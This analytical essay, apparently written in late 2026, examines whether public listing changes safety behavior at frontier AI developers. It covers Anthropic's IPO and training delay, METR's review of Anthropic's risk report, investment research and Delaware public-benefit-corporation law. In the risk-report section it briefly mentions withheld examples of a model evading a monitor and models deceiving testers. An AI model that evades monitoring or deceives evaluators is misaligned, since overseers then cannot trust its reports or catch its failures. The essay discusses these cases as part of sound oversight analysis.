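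Four days later OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its successive base models predicted OpenAI code they had not seen. Researchers call the size of the prediction errors the loss, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. METR, the outside evaluator, used the figures to calculate that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. A competitor could do the same calculation, and would probably learn more about OpenAI's research from it than it could learn about Anthropic's from $895 billion of computing contracts.

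OpenAI published results and targets but kept secret the more valuable methods behind them, much as Bhattacharya and Ritter would predict for a company that will soon need a lot of outside money. It also chose the measurements, and nobody outside could check whether the tasks were typical. OpenAI is free to stop publishing the series when the numbers become embarrassing, whereas a listed company that dropped a figure investors had come to rely on would at least face questions from analysts.

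OpenAI already had a draft S-1 with the SEC and expected to sell shares in 2027, so it was not purely private in the relevant sense, and its lawyers were presumably reading these posts with an IPO in mind. If they were, they still let OpenAI publish a great deal. The episode suggests that a developer's eagerness to impress researchers, customers and future investors can affect what it discloses more than being listed does.

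### The examples missing from Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has voluntarily published reports on the dangers of its models for years. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has separate sections on redactions and external review. An outside reviewer can see material that the public can't, so it can judge whether the public version gives a fair impression.

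In October 2026 METR reviewed the part of the report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

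Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Developers have legitimate reasons to leave out such examples. A detailed account of how a model evaded a monitor could help an attacker, or enter the training data of a future model that might learn from it. The public cannot tell whether those were Anthropic's reasons. But the omission shows that a developer can publish a long safety report, invite a critic to check it and still leave outsiders with a more favorable impression than the full evidence supports.

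This doesn't show that the stock market made Anthropic secretive. Private developers also leave things out, and METR published its review on October 20, six days before the public S-1 and a month before the listing. Anthropic had been preparing to sell shares since at least June, so its lawyers might have influenced the report, but nothing public shows that they did.

### Will lawyers make safety reports more guarded?

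Legal caution after a listing could still make safety disclosure worse. Safety researchers usually write to persuade other researchers, so they include exact failure rates and frank guesses about what might go wrong. These statements give shareholders the most to sue over, so a listed company's lawyers may ask for vaguer language or later publication. They might also prefer to share the details only with outside evaluators who sign confidentiality agreements, leaving the public to rely on what the evaluators were allowed to say.

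The evidence from the months before the listing is mildly reassuring. Companies about to sell shares usually say as little as they can, partly because the law restricts publicity that might promote the sale. But three days after announcing its confidential filing, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the co-founder Jack Clark. It warned that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. It also disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause at the same time.

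Amodei announced the training delay when Anthropic was already listed, which supports the same conclusion. But announcing a responsible decision is easier than publishing an embarrassing test result. A company can continue to talk openly about dangers in general while becoming careful about what it says of its own failures. Nobody has published a systematic comparison of developers' safety reports before and after a listing.

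Anthropic's next risk report would allow a better test if the company again gives METR or another reviewer the full version. The reviewer could then compare the omissions with those from the summer, when Anthropic was private. The reviewer could also record how many examples Anthropic removed, and how many it removed for security reasons, without revealing their contents.

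## Whether stock markets push a company to sacrifice safety

Defenders of private ownership fear that a listed developer will cut safety work or release models too early to please shareholders. Research on ordinary companies gives this fear some support, though most of it concerns investment and patents, not safety. In the first direct case at a frontier developer, Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it delayed a major training run, eleven days after its IPO. This seems to count against the fear, but less than the size of the rise suggests, because the delay probably cost shareholders very little.

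### Votes, share prices and forecasts

Shareholders can pressure a company directly by voting. A fund that wants faster releases can buy shares, nominate its own candidates for the board and ask other shareholders to vote for them. Many boards would rather compromise than fight such a campaign, so the fund may get what it wants without a vote.

The share price can influence a company even if shareholders never vote. Suppose a listed developer pauses a training run and its shares fall from $100 to $75. An employee with 10,000 shares loses $250,000 on paper, and a competitor's job offer looks better. The company has to give a new recruit who was promised $300,000 in stock 4,000 shares instead of 3,000. If it needs another $30 billion for chips, it has to sell 400 million shares instead of 300 million. The lower price also makes the company cheaper to buy, and the buyer might end the pause.

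Managers may also put pressure on themselves. Analysts publish forecasts of a listed company's quarterly profit, and executives dislike missing them. An executive who expects to fall slightly short of the forecast for the quarter ending in March could put off hiring safety testers until April, or release a model earlier, even if no shareholder asked for it.

Special voting shares protect founders from the first kind of pressure and from hostile takeovers, but do much less about the rest.

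| Source of pressure | Do special voting shares block it? | Does staying private avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' votes | Yes, while the founders hold a majority | Partly; large investors can still negotiate rights by contract |
| Hostile takeovers | Yes | Yes, if the company restricts sales of its shares |
| Staff pay in stock | No | Partly; the price changes less often |
| Later fundraising | No | No |
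| Managers' wish to meet forecasts | No, although founders risk less by missing one | Partly; private investors see forecasts too |

Anthropic's founders can outvote every other shareholder on general matters, but they can't control whether investors buy the stock or employees watch its price. Fundraising is unlikely to be urgent soon, because after its November share sales Anthropic had more than three times the cash it expected to need for its computing commitments in the year to September 2027. The share price will matter more later, when larger bills come due.

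### What studies of ordinary companies found

The best-known evidence about forecasts is a survey of 401 finance executives in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005). It asked what they would do if their company looked likely to miss its quarterly earnings target. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value. More than three-quarters agreed that executives want to hit targets partly to protect their own reputations, a motive that could also apply to a founder who holds a majority of the votes.

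Later studies of companies' actual spending broadly agree with the survey, which matters because executives might not do what they told the researchers. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) found that research spending grew more slowly at companies that just met analysts' forecasts than at those that just missed. Executives at the companies that just missed also earned less. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2017) found that companies held back investment when their chief executives were about to gain the right to sell a lot of stock.

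Studies comparing listed and private companies have less consistent findings. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, matched listed and private American companies by size and industry. The private companies invested an average of 6.8% of their assets each year, compared with 3.7% for the listed ones. They also responded much more strongly when their investment opportunities improved. The gap was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which is consistent with managers of listed companies investing less because they fear the market's reaction.

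In *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms*, Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) found the opposite using US corporate tax returns. Listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research. Companies also put a larger share of their investment into research after going public, and a smaller share after going private again. Asker and colleagues could easily have missed this because their data came from accounting firms' private clients and covered physical investment.

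Gilje and Taillard (2016) also disagree with Asker and colleagues. In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, they studied 74,670 American natural gas projects and found that private companies responded less than listed ones when drilling became more attractive. When the new opportunities needed a lot of capital, private companies tended to sell them to listed ones. Frontier AI also needs a lot of capital, so it is much more like an expensive gas project than like the small businesses in a typical sample of private companies.

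Companies that go public may differ from those that don't in ways researchers can't see. To get around this problem, Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied American companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003, some of which later withdrew. A company was more likely to withdraw if the Nasdaq fell in the two months after it filed. Such a fall has little to do with the quality of one company's research, so Bernstein could use it to separate the effect of listing from differences between companies that list and those that don't.

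The companies that went public produced about as many patents as before, but the quality of those patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by roughly 40% relative to companies that stayed private. Skilled inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed did less original work. But the companies also recruited new inventors and bought more technology from outside, so they kept innovating in a different way.

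Bernstein also found that quality fell less where the chief executive chaired the board, and so had less reason to fear dismissal. This somewhat supports the case for founder control. Anthropic is close to this arrangement, since Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister chairs the board.

Acharya and Xu (2017), in *Financial Dependence and Innovation*, found that the effect of listing depends on the industry. In industries that rely heavily on outside money, listed companies had more patents than similar private ones, and their patents were better and more original. Listing made no significant difference in industries that could mostly fund their own investment. Anthropic and OpenAI need outside money, so on this evidence a listing might well improve their research. Bernstein's method isolates cause and effect better, but his result averages over many kinds of company, few of which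 needed nearly as much money.

### From patents to safety

Safety testing resembles research in that the company pays for it now, the benefits are uncertain and come later, and investors can't easily judge its quality. An executive looking for quick savings could cut either one. Bernstein's finding about departing inventors also points to a risk for safety teams, which depend on a small number of people who could easily find work elsewhere.

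But most of these studies test whether companies invest too little, while people who worry about frontier AI mostly fear that developers will build too much too quickly. If going public made developers invest less, like the listed companies in Asker and colleagues' sample, they would order fewer chips and AI would advance more slowly. If it made them more innovative, as Acharya and Xu's results suggest, their models might become dangerous sooner. Investors can also object to rapid expansion, as they did to Meta's AI spending in October 2025.

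A company that neglects good research eventually hurts its own shareholders, so patient shareholders should object. But neglecting safety may mostly hurt other people, so even a very patient shareholder might not mind, and giving managers more time would not fix that.

*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury records with analysts' earnings forecasts. Injury rates were 5–15% higher when a company met or just beat the forecast than when it missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. When companies met or just beat forecasts, employees also had heavier workloads and discretionary spending was unusually low. The link between injuries and meeting forecasts was weaker where unions were stronger and where injuries raised a company's insurance premiums more.

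Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) reported in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* that injury rates fell by more than a tenth after private equity firms bought listed companies and took them private, but not after the firms bought companies that were already private. This fits the idea that stock market pressure makes work more dangerous, though new owners also change many other things.

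Mining is a counterexample, because injuries fell when Congress required listed mine owners to report safety problems to investors. Investors can evidently push a company toward safety or away from it, depending on how much they know about its safety problems and what those problems cost them. There is fairly strong evidence that some managers cut corners on safety to meet a forecast, but it is much less clear that listing by itself makes a company more dangerous.

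All of these studies also count injuries that happen often, whereas a frontier developer could skimp on testing and report slightly better quarterly results for years before anything went badly wrong.

### Anthropic delays a training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei set out a plan for slowing AI development and announced several steps Anthropic was taking by itself. The best known was a delay in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data.

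Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes a statement that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

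Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. They came mainly from the teams that train models and run them for users. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect models customers were already using.

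Amodei also promised that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a frontier model before using that model to improve the next one. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

He still opposed stopping AI development altogether, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he expects benefits from AI. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his view that AI companies should nonetheless "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

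### Why the shares rose

Anthropic's shares were up about 7% when the market opened that morning. They closed at $106.45, up 15.86% and their highest close since the listing, according to the Korean market report *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). The simplest reading is that investors liked the delay. 정 reports that some in the market thought stronger safety measures had made the company more trustworthy.

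However, the shares had started rising before the announcement. They had fallen as low as $73.85 the previous week, well below the offer price of $83, and Monday was their second consecutive day with a double-digit gain, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Monday's 15.86% rise to $106.45 means they closed at about $91.88 on the previous trading day, so they must have gained more than $8 that day, before Amodei had published anything. 정 thinks bargain hunters also contributed to Monday's rise.

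Investors also had other news about Anthropic to consider. Over the weekend, rumors spread that it had made a breakthrough in using AI to break encryption. Some experts thought the claims were exaggerated, and Nolan noted that Anthropic had not confirmed them. Reuters then reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Cybersecurity stocks jumped that day, with Cloudflare up 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1%. People may have bought Anthropic's stock because its models suddenly looked more powerful, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding it for caution.

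AI stocks generally did well that Monday. Alphabet, a competitor that also owns part of Anthropic, rose 7.4%, while the Nasdaq index rose 1.45%. Subtracting the index's rise leaves a gain of about 14 percentage points for Anthropic, but nobody can tell how much of that came from the delay, the encryption news or the rebound.

Anthropic's shares reached a record $123.18 during trading on December 3, as US agencies said recent advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to the encryption in use (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026)).

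Financial journalists wrote most of the published explanations, and few investors seem to have given their own. The Chinese financial site 中财网 acknowledged that the delay could give competitors more time to win business customers, but it thought investors were not especially worried. It reported that analysts' average target for the share price was still about $153 (*Anthropic延迟AI模型训练 安全优先ANT股仍看好*, 2026).

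The share price therefore shows no sign that investors punished the delay, although the encryption news could have hidden a modest negative reaction. This is not enough evidence to conclude that investors will pay for safety.

### What the delay cost

Delaying pretraining from November to January was unlikely to make Anthropic miss a forecast for the current quarter, and the studies of earnings targets would predict trouble when a company risks missing one. Even with a November start, the new model would not have earned anything before the end of 2026. Anthropic's revenue all came from models it had already trained, and by 中财网's figures it had reached an annualized $81 billion by the end of October, up $10 billion in a month.

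It may even have saved some money. Anthropic had been paying for expensive short-term computing, and chips that are not pretraining a new model can serve customers or improve existing models. Better security also protects shareholders, because the weights are much of what they own and a thief could copy them. Alignment work is partly commercial too, because customers want a model that does what they ask.

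Under StanislavKrym's LessWrong post, the commenter Archimedes asked whether the delay was merely part of the normal training cycle, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and need its chips for the next stage of their training. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. Both points are reasonable, and outsiders can't settle the question without seeing what Anthropic had planned for November.

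The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it suspected this was slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland notes that Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods on smaller models in the meantime and use those improvements when the big run starts, which would make up much of the lost time.

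The 14-day wait had a larger effect in the group's model. If Anthropic kept to it while AI was increasingly improving itself, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the figures for the longer wait assume that it applies to every small improvement in a model.

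Lifland's estimate is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that six weeks is a large sacrifice in a close race. If research continues and Anthropic makes up nearly all the time, the delay slows AI by only a few days, and shareholders lose only those few days of progress. If Anthropic can't make up the time, shareholders lose more and AI slows down more. Either way, shareholders' losses should be roughly proportional to the safety benefits. Lifland's account seems closer to the truth, because pretraining is only part of developing a better product.

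RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argued that critics had overlooked Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 people, which may turn out to be the more expensive one. Experienced researchers are scarce and Anthropic moved the first group indefinitely, so it will lose some of the improvements they would have made to its models.

### Did founder control make the delay possible?

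Shareholders could not have voted Amodei out over the delay, because the founders control the general vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board. But shareholders didn't try, and eleven days would hardly have been long enough to organize a campaign at any company. Founder control might have mattered if the shares had fallen by a third and stayed that low until the next annual meeting.

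It could still have influenced the decision in advance. An executive who knows that shareholders can't remove him may take risks that others would avoid, and outsiders can't see campaigns that never happened. Bernstein's finding about secure chief executives suggests this effect is real.

Anthropic's record suggests that the founders did not need their extra votes to slow down, at least while the company was private. They received those votes only at the IPO. Before then, in August, Anthropic reported that it had no plans to release a stronger model, known as "Model 2", outside the company (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

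Anthropic also disclosed in its S-1 that it had delayed pretraining a frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. This may be the same delay that Amodei announced on November 30, but Anthropic did not name the model or say when the delay happened, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). If it was the same one, Anthropic had made at least part of the decision before it had any public shareholders, and careful readers of the filing already knew about it. The announcement would then be poor evidence of how a listed company makes such decisions, and the market's calm would be less surprising.

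Anthropic had warned buyers of its shares, in general terms, that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026)). Investors who strongly objected could have bought something else, so Anthropic's first public shareholders were probably more tolerant of delays than most investors.

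Amodei also had reasons to act that were unrelated to votes. Nolan reported that more than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on the day of the listing, and that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company. A developer whose staff care this much about safety may prefer a short delay to losing them, whether or not it is listed.

### OpenAI's slowdowns as a private company

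OpenAI, which had no public share price and no founders with special votes, also slowed down in 2026. It paused some of its research and training that summer, and in August it was slowing the release of Astra, its next model, because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios. "Critical" is the highest risk level in OpenAI's safety policy.

| Slowdown in 2026 | Status at the time | Main reason given |
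|---|---|---|
| OpenAI freezes some experiments and pauses a major training run | Private | Safety |
| OpenAI slows the release of Astra | Private | Possible critical cyber capabilities |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by more than a month, as disclosed in October | Private | Protecting its weights from theft |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks, as announced on November 30 | Listed | Security and alignment |

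Delaying a model was probably a harder business decision for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI's Astra was nearly ready to sell, so each week of delay cost the company sales it could have made almost immediately, while Anthropic had not started training the model it postponed. But OpenAI had more obvious reasons to slow down after the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei says Anthropic's November delay was voluntary, which makes it more impressive if he is right.

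Even so, OpenAI did not fall far behind. By late October, Mowshowitz was calling Astra impressive and listing it among the reasons Anthropic had struggled in the third quarter. A developer can apparently delay a strong model briefly and still take customers from competitors.

Each company's slowdown may also have made the other's less risky. In August an AI analyst told Axios that if Anthropic kept going while others slowed, it would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first. By the end of November OpenAI had slowed too, and RogerDearnaley estimated that it had done so by about as much as Anthropic was proposing to. A six-week delay is much less risky when the closest competitor has just had a similar one, and a stock market listing does little to change that.

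## Whether the public-benefit duty binds directors

Dario Amodei chose to delay Anthropic's training run, though no law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware PBCs, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of others materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit. If that duty strictly bound directors, a board could not stop making such choices just because they became expensive. In practice, very few people can enforce it, and directors who studied the risks and released a dangerous model anyway would probably win in court. The duty is more useful for protecting a board that already wants to be careful.

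### What the statute requires of a board

A Delaware PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, almost any benefit to people other than the stockholders qualifies, including a reduction in harm. For example, Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, promises to help make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs.

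A public benefit corporation writes its own statement of public benefit and can change it. Anthropic's 2021 charter promised to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026). Later versions changed the ending to "the long-term benefit of humanity".

The statute requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and the company's stated public benefit, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. If a three-month delay would cost investors $2 billion and make a serious cyberattack slightly less likely, the directors have to decide for themselves whether the lower risk is worth the money.

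At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted the benefit. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of the results. The board chooses the objectives and assesses the results itself. It does not have to publish the statement or use an outside standard unless the company's charter or bylaws require it.

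A developer could therefore set itself a target of 50 safety papers, report that it had published 60, and leave out how often its models deceived testers. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) thought Anthropic had wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, worried that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" might not even ask the right questions.

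Going public helps a little here, because a company with many shareholders can hardly keep its public-benefit statement secret, and investors could sue for fraud if the facts in it were false.

### Who can sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

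At Anthropic's offer price of $83, a $2 million holding was 24,097 shares. One investor with that many could sue, or 100 investors with 241 shares each could sue together. The number needed falls when the share price rises, because the $2 million test uses the share price on the day the suit begins.

| Company | Status | Smallest holding that can sue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at its $852 billion valuation | Private | 2%, worth $17.0 billion |
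| Anthropic in May 2026, at $965 billion | Private | 2%, worth $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic at the offer price of $83 | Listed | $2 million, or 24,097 shares |
| Anthropic at its November 30 close of $106.45 | Listed | $2 million, or 18,789 shares |

Going public therefore greatly widened the right to sue. In May, only the largest investors, or a group that included some of them, could have sued Anthropic's directors. Now anyone who holds $2 million of its shares can. That probably includes many early employees, who may know far more than other shareholders about how the board handled a risk. Going public doesn't widen the right to sue at a company worth less than $100 million, because 2% of its shares are worth less than $2 million.

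Even so, shareholders of an ordinary company can sue more easily. According to the legal casebook publisher H2O, they need no minimum holding to bring a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. A single share can be enough. Delaware's legislators presumably worried that activists would buy a few shares in a PBC and sue over every decision they disliked.

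The people a public benefit corporation harms have no right to sue over how its directors balance competing interests. If criminals use a developer's model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital may be able to sue the developer for negligence. But it cannot argue that the directors failed to weigh its patients' interests, because under the statute the directors owe no duty to the hospital or the patients.

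If Anthropic were publicly traded, a hospital or a campaign group could buy $2 million of its stock and sue as a shareholder, which it could not easily do at a private company. It would have to buy the stock before the decision it wanted to challenge, because a shareholder bringing a derivative suit must normally have owned shares when the directors made that decision.

### Why a suit would probably fail

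Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a new model can help someone break into a power grid. The directors read the report, question the testers for an afternoon and vote to release the model because a competitor is about to release a similar one. A shareholder with 25,000 shares sues, claiming the board put revenue ahead of humanity.

Under the statute, directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." These directors studied the evidence, so they were informed. Owning Anthropic stock does not by itself give them a conflict of interest, even if the release makes them richer. And some sensible people would agree that holding the model back would achieve little if the competitor's was just as dangerous. The shareholder would probably lose before any director had to testify.

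The directors would probably pay no damages even if a judge found that they had failed to balance the three interests. Unless the charter provides otherwise, such a failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when the directors have no conflict of interest, and Delaware companies commonly excuse directors from paying damages for lesser faults. The court could still order the company to withdraw the model, but by then customers might have been using it for a year. The shareholder would also have paid lawyers to win a case that could lower the value of her shares.

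The directors would be at greater legal risk if they had approved the release on the chief executive's word, without asking for test results. But that could expose them to liability at an ordinary company too. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A similar suit against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes ended in a $237.5 million settlement.

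PBC directors have this duty of oversight as well, and shareholders can enforce it without owning 2% of the company or $2 million of its stock. A breach is hard to prove because shareholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, but a board that ignored safety altogether would probably face more legal risk from this duty than from the balancing duty.

The balancing duty's lenient test also protects a board that decides to hold a model back. Shareholders who objected to the lost sales would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, hadn't informed themselves or had made a decision no sensible person would approve. Informed directors without a conflict are therefore fairly safe whether they release the model or hold it back.

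### Selling the company

The PBC form makes the clearest difference when a company is for sale. Since the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 *Revlon* decision, directors of an ordinary company who decide to sell control of it have had to seek the best price they can reasonably get, even if they think a lower bidder would treat the public better.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the problem to Ortutay using Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk offered $54.20 a share, 38% above the price before he revealed his stake in the company. Gadinis said this was so much more than the board's advisers thought Twitter was worth that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the effect on public debate as well as the price.

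Gadinis simplifies the law a little. A Delaware board can refuse to sell if it honestly believes shareholders will do better by waiting, as a court confirmed in 2011 when Airgas, an industrial gas company, fought off a competitor's bid. But Twitter's directors could hardly have argued this if their own advisers thought the company was worth much less than Musk's offer. Distrust of Musk alone would not have justified refusing.

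In July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a Delaware court ruled for the first time on what PBC directors owe when they sell control. The case concerned MPower Financing, a private PBC that lends to international students. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) gives a full account.

By early 2025 MPower was about to fall below the minimum cash its lenders required. Two funds that held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its stock offered to rescue it. The day before the deadline, they raised their offer from $15 million to $20 million and asked for the right to convert their debt into shares, which would give them nearly 85% of the company.

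The funds would get the shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round four years earlier, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Another shareholder's 10% stake in MPower would shrink to about 2%.

Three independent directors hired their own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for better offers and approved the deal. Holders of more than half of the stock demanded a vote but did not get one. Holders of about 30% then sued, claiming the directors should have searched harder for a better price.

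Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. He reasoned that a duty to get the best price would contradict the statute, which requires PBC directors to balance price against other interests. He left open whether courts should examine a PBC's sale more strictly than its other decisions, because he found that the directors had passed the statute's lenient test. The plaintiffs had at first attacked only the search for a better price. Late in the case, they also claimed that the directors had failed to balance the other interests, but they offered no facts to support this.

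Cook also gave directors very wide latitude under the "ordinary, sound judgment" part of the test. In his view, a decision fails it only if it amounts to waste, meaning the company gets essentially nothing in return, and MPower got money it badly needed. If later courts apply the same reading to AI, an informed and disinterested board could almost never fail this part of the test by releasing a dangerous model, because the release would bring in revenue however much it harmed other people.

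The ruling confirmed that directors can rely on the balancing duty to defeat claims by investors who want a higher price. It did not establish whether directors can be held liable for neglecting the public, because the plaintiffs were investors who had lost money and were not suing on behalf of MPower's students.

Company lawyers have mostly welcomed the Delaware ruling. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, whose firm represents Anthropic, conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that an informed board with no conflicts and a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered all three interests. That may encourage some directors to think about the public,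 but a careless board could add a paragraph to its minutes without giving those interests serious thought.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is likely to face Twitter's dilemma soon, because Anthropic's founders can vote down a merger and the OpenAI Foundation can veto a sale. Both companies are more likely to face MPower's predicament, because they have promised their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

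A developer that ran short of cash might have to choose between a chipmaker offering a high price for control and an investor offering less but promising to keep the safety team. An ordinary board would find it hard to justify the lower offer. A PBC's board could accept either offer, and its shareholders would struggle to overturn the decision. If the developer were listed, shareholders would normally get a vote, because Nasdaq requires one before a company issues enough shares to hand over control. Nasdaq can waive this rule for a company in serious financial trouble.

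### Abandoning PBC status

A PBC can end the balancing duty by removing the public benefit provisions from its charter. Until 2020 this required the votes of two-thirds of the outstanding stock. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) contains a separate section on the votes required for such changes, but the legislature has since removed it. The ordinary rule for changing a charter now applies, so the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the votes approve it.

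Legislators were mainly trying to make the form easier to adopt. Delaware's original 2013 act let shareholders who objected to their company becoming a PBC demand a buyout at a fair price. Removing such obstacles probably encouraged more companies to become PBCs, but it also made it easier for them to stop being PBCs.

At Anthropic, the founders have about 55% of the general vote. Unless the charter requires a larger majority, they could approve the change alone, whereas under the old rule they would have needed another 12% or so.

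To leave the public benefit corporation form, the founders would first need the board's approval. Ortutay reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust directly elects three of the seven directors and the other shareholders elect three, so the founders can choose the latter three. The trust nominates the seventh, but only with the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If the seventh director sided with the three the founders had elected, the board could vote four to three to propose leaving the form.

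OpenAI would need its foundation's approval to change its mission. A developer without a body that has that power can drop its public benefit corporation status whenever its controlling owner likes, as xAI did in Nevada.

### How listed benefit companies have fared

Investors no longer regard the public benefit corporation (PBC) as a curiosity. The law firm Weil counted nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that were listed in 2026 or planned to list soon. Anthropic is by far the most valuable. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

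Veeva has the best record among the older PBCs. It went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and became the first listed company to convert to a PBC in 2021, with about 99% of votes cast in favor. Its annual revenue grew from $1.5 billion before the conversion to $2.7 billion four years later, so the form evidently did not stop it from growing. But its stated benefit rarely conflicts with selling software, so the two have been easy for its directors to balance.

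The insurer Lemonade and the glasses retailer Warby Parker were already PBCs when they listed, and their shareholders did worse. Lemonade sold its shares at $29 in July 2020. They rose above $180 early the next year and fell below $15 in 2023. Warby Parker's shares closed at $54.49 on their first day in September 2021 and at $13.49 at the end of 2022. Shares in many young technology companies that were ordinary corporations fell just as far when interest rates rose, so the PBC form probably didn't cause the losses.

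Lemonade and Warby Parker both do some good at modest cost. Lemonade gives leftover premiums to charities its customers choose, a little over $2 million in 2021, and Warby Parker donates a pair of glasses for each pair it sells. These programs also attract customers. Neither company has had to decide whether to withhold its main product for the public's sake, so investors' tolerance of these programs is weak evidence that they would tolerate a long delay in a frontier AI developer's product release.

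Danone, the French food company, had a much more public conflict. In June 2020 its shareholders voted by more than 99% to make it a *société à mission*, a French legal form similar to the public benefit corporation. Emmanuel Faber, its chairman and chief executive, told them they had toppled the statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits. Nine months later the board removed him. The investment funds Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners had been campaigning for change because Danone was underperforming competitors such as Nestlé.

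Danone kept its mission, and it had real commercial problems, so Faber might well have lost his job at an ordinary company too. But his case shows that shareholders can approve a mission almost unanimously and still want its main champion gone when returns disappoint. The French corporate form did not protect him from that, and the Delaware form would not have either, so if Amodei is safer than Faber was, it is because of the founders' votes.

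### Permission without obligation

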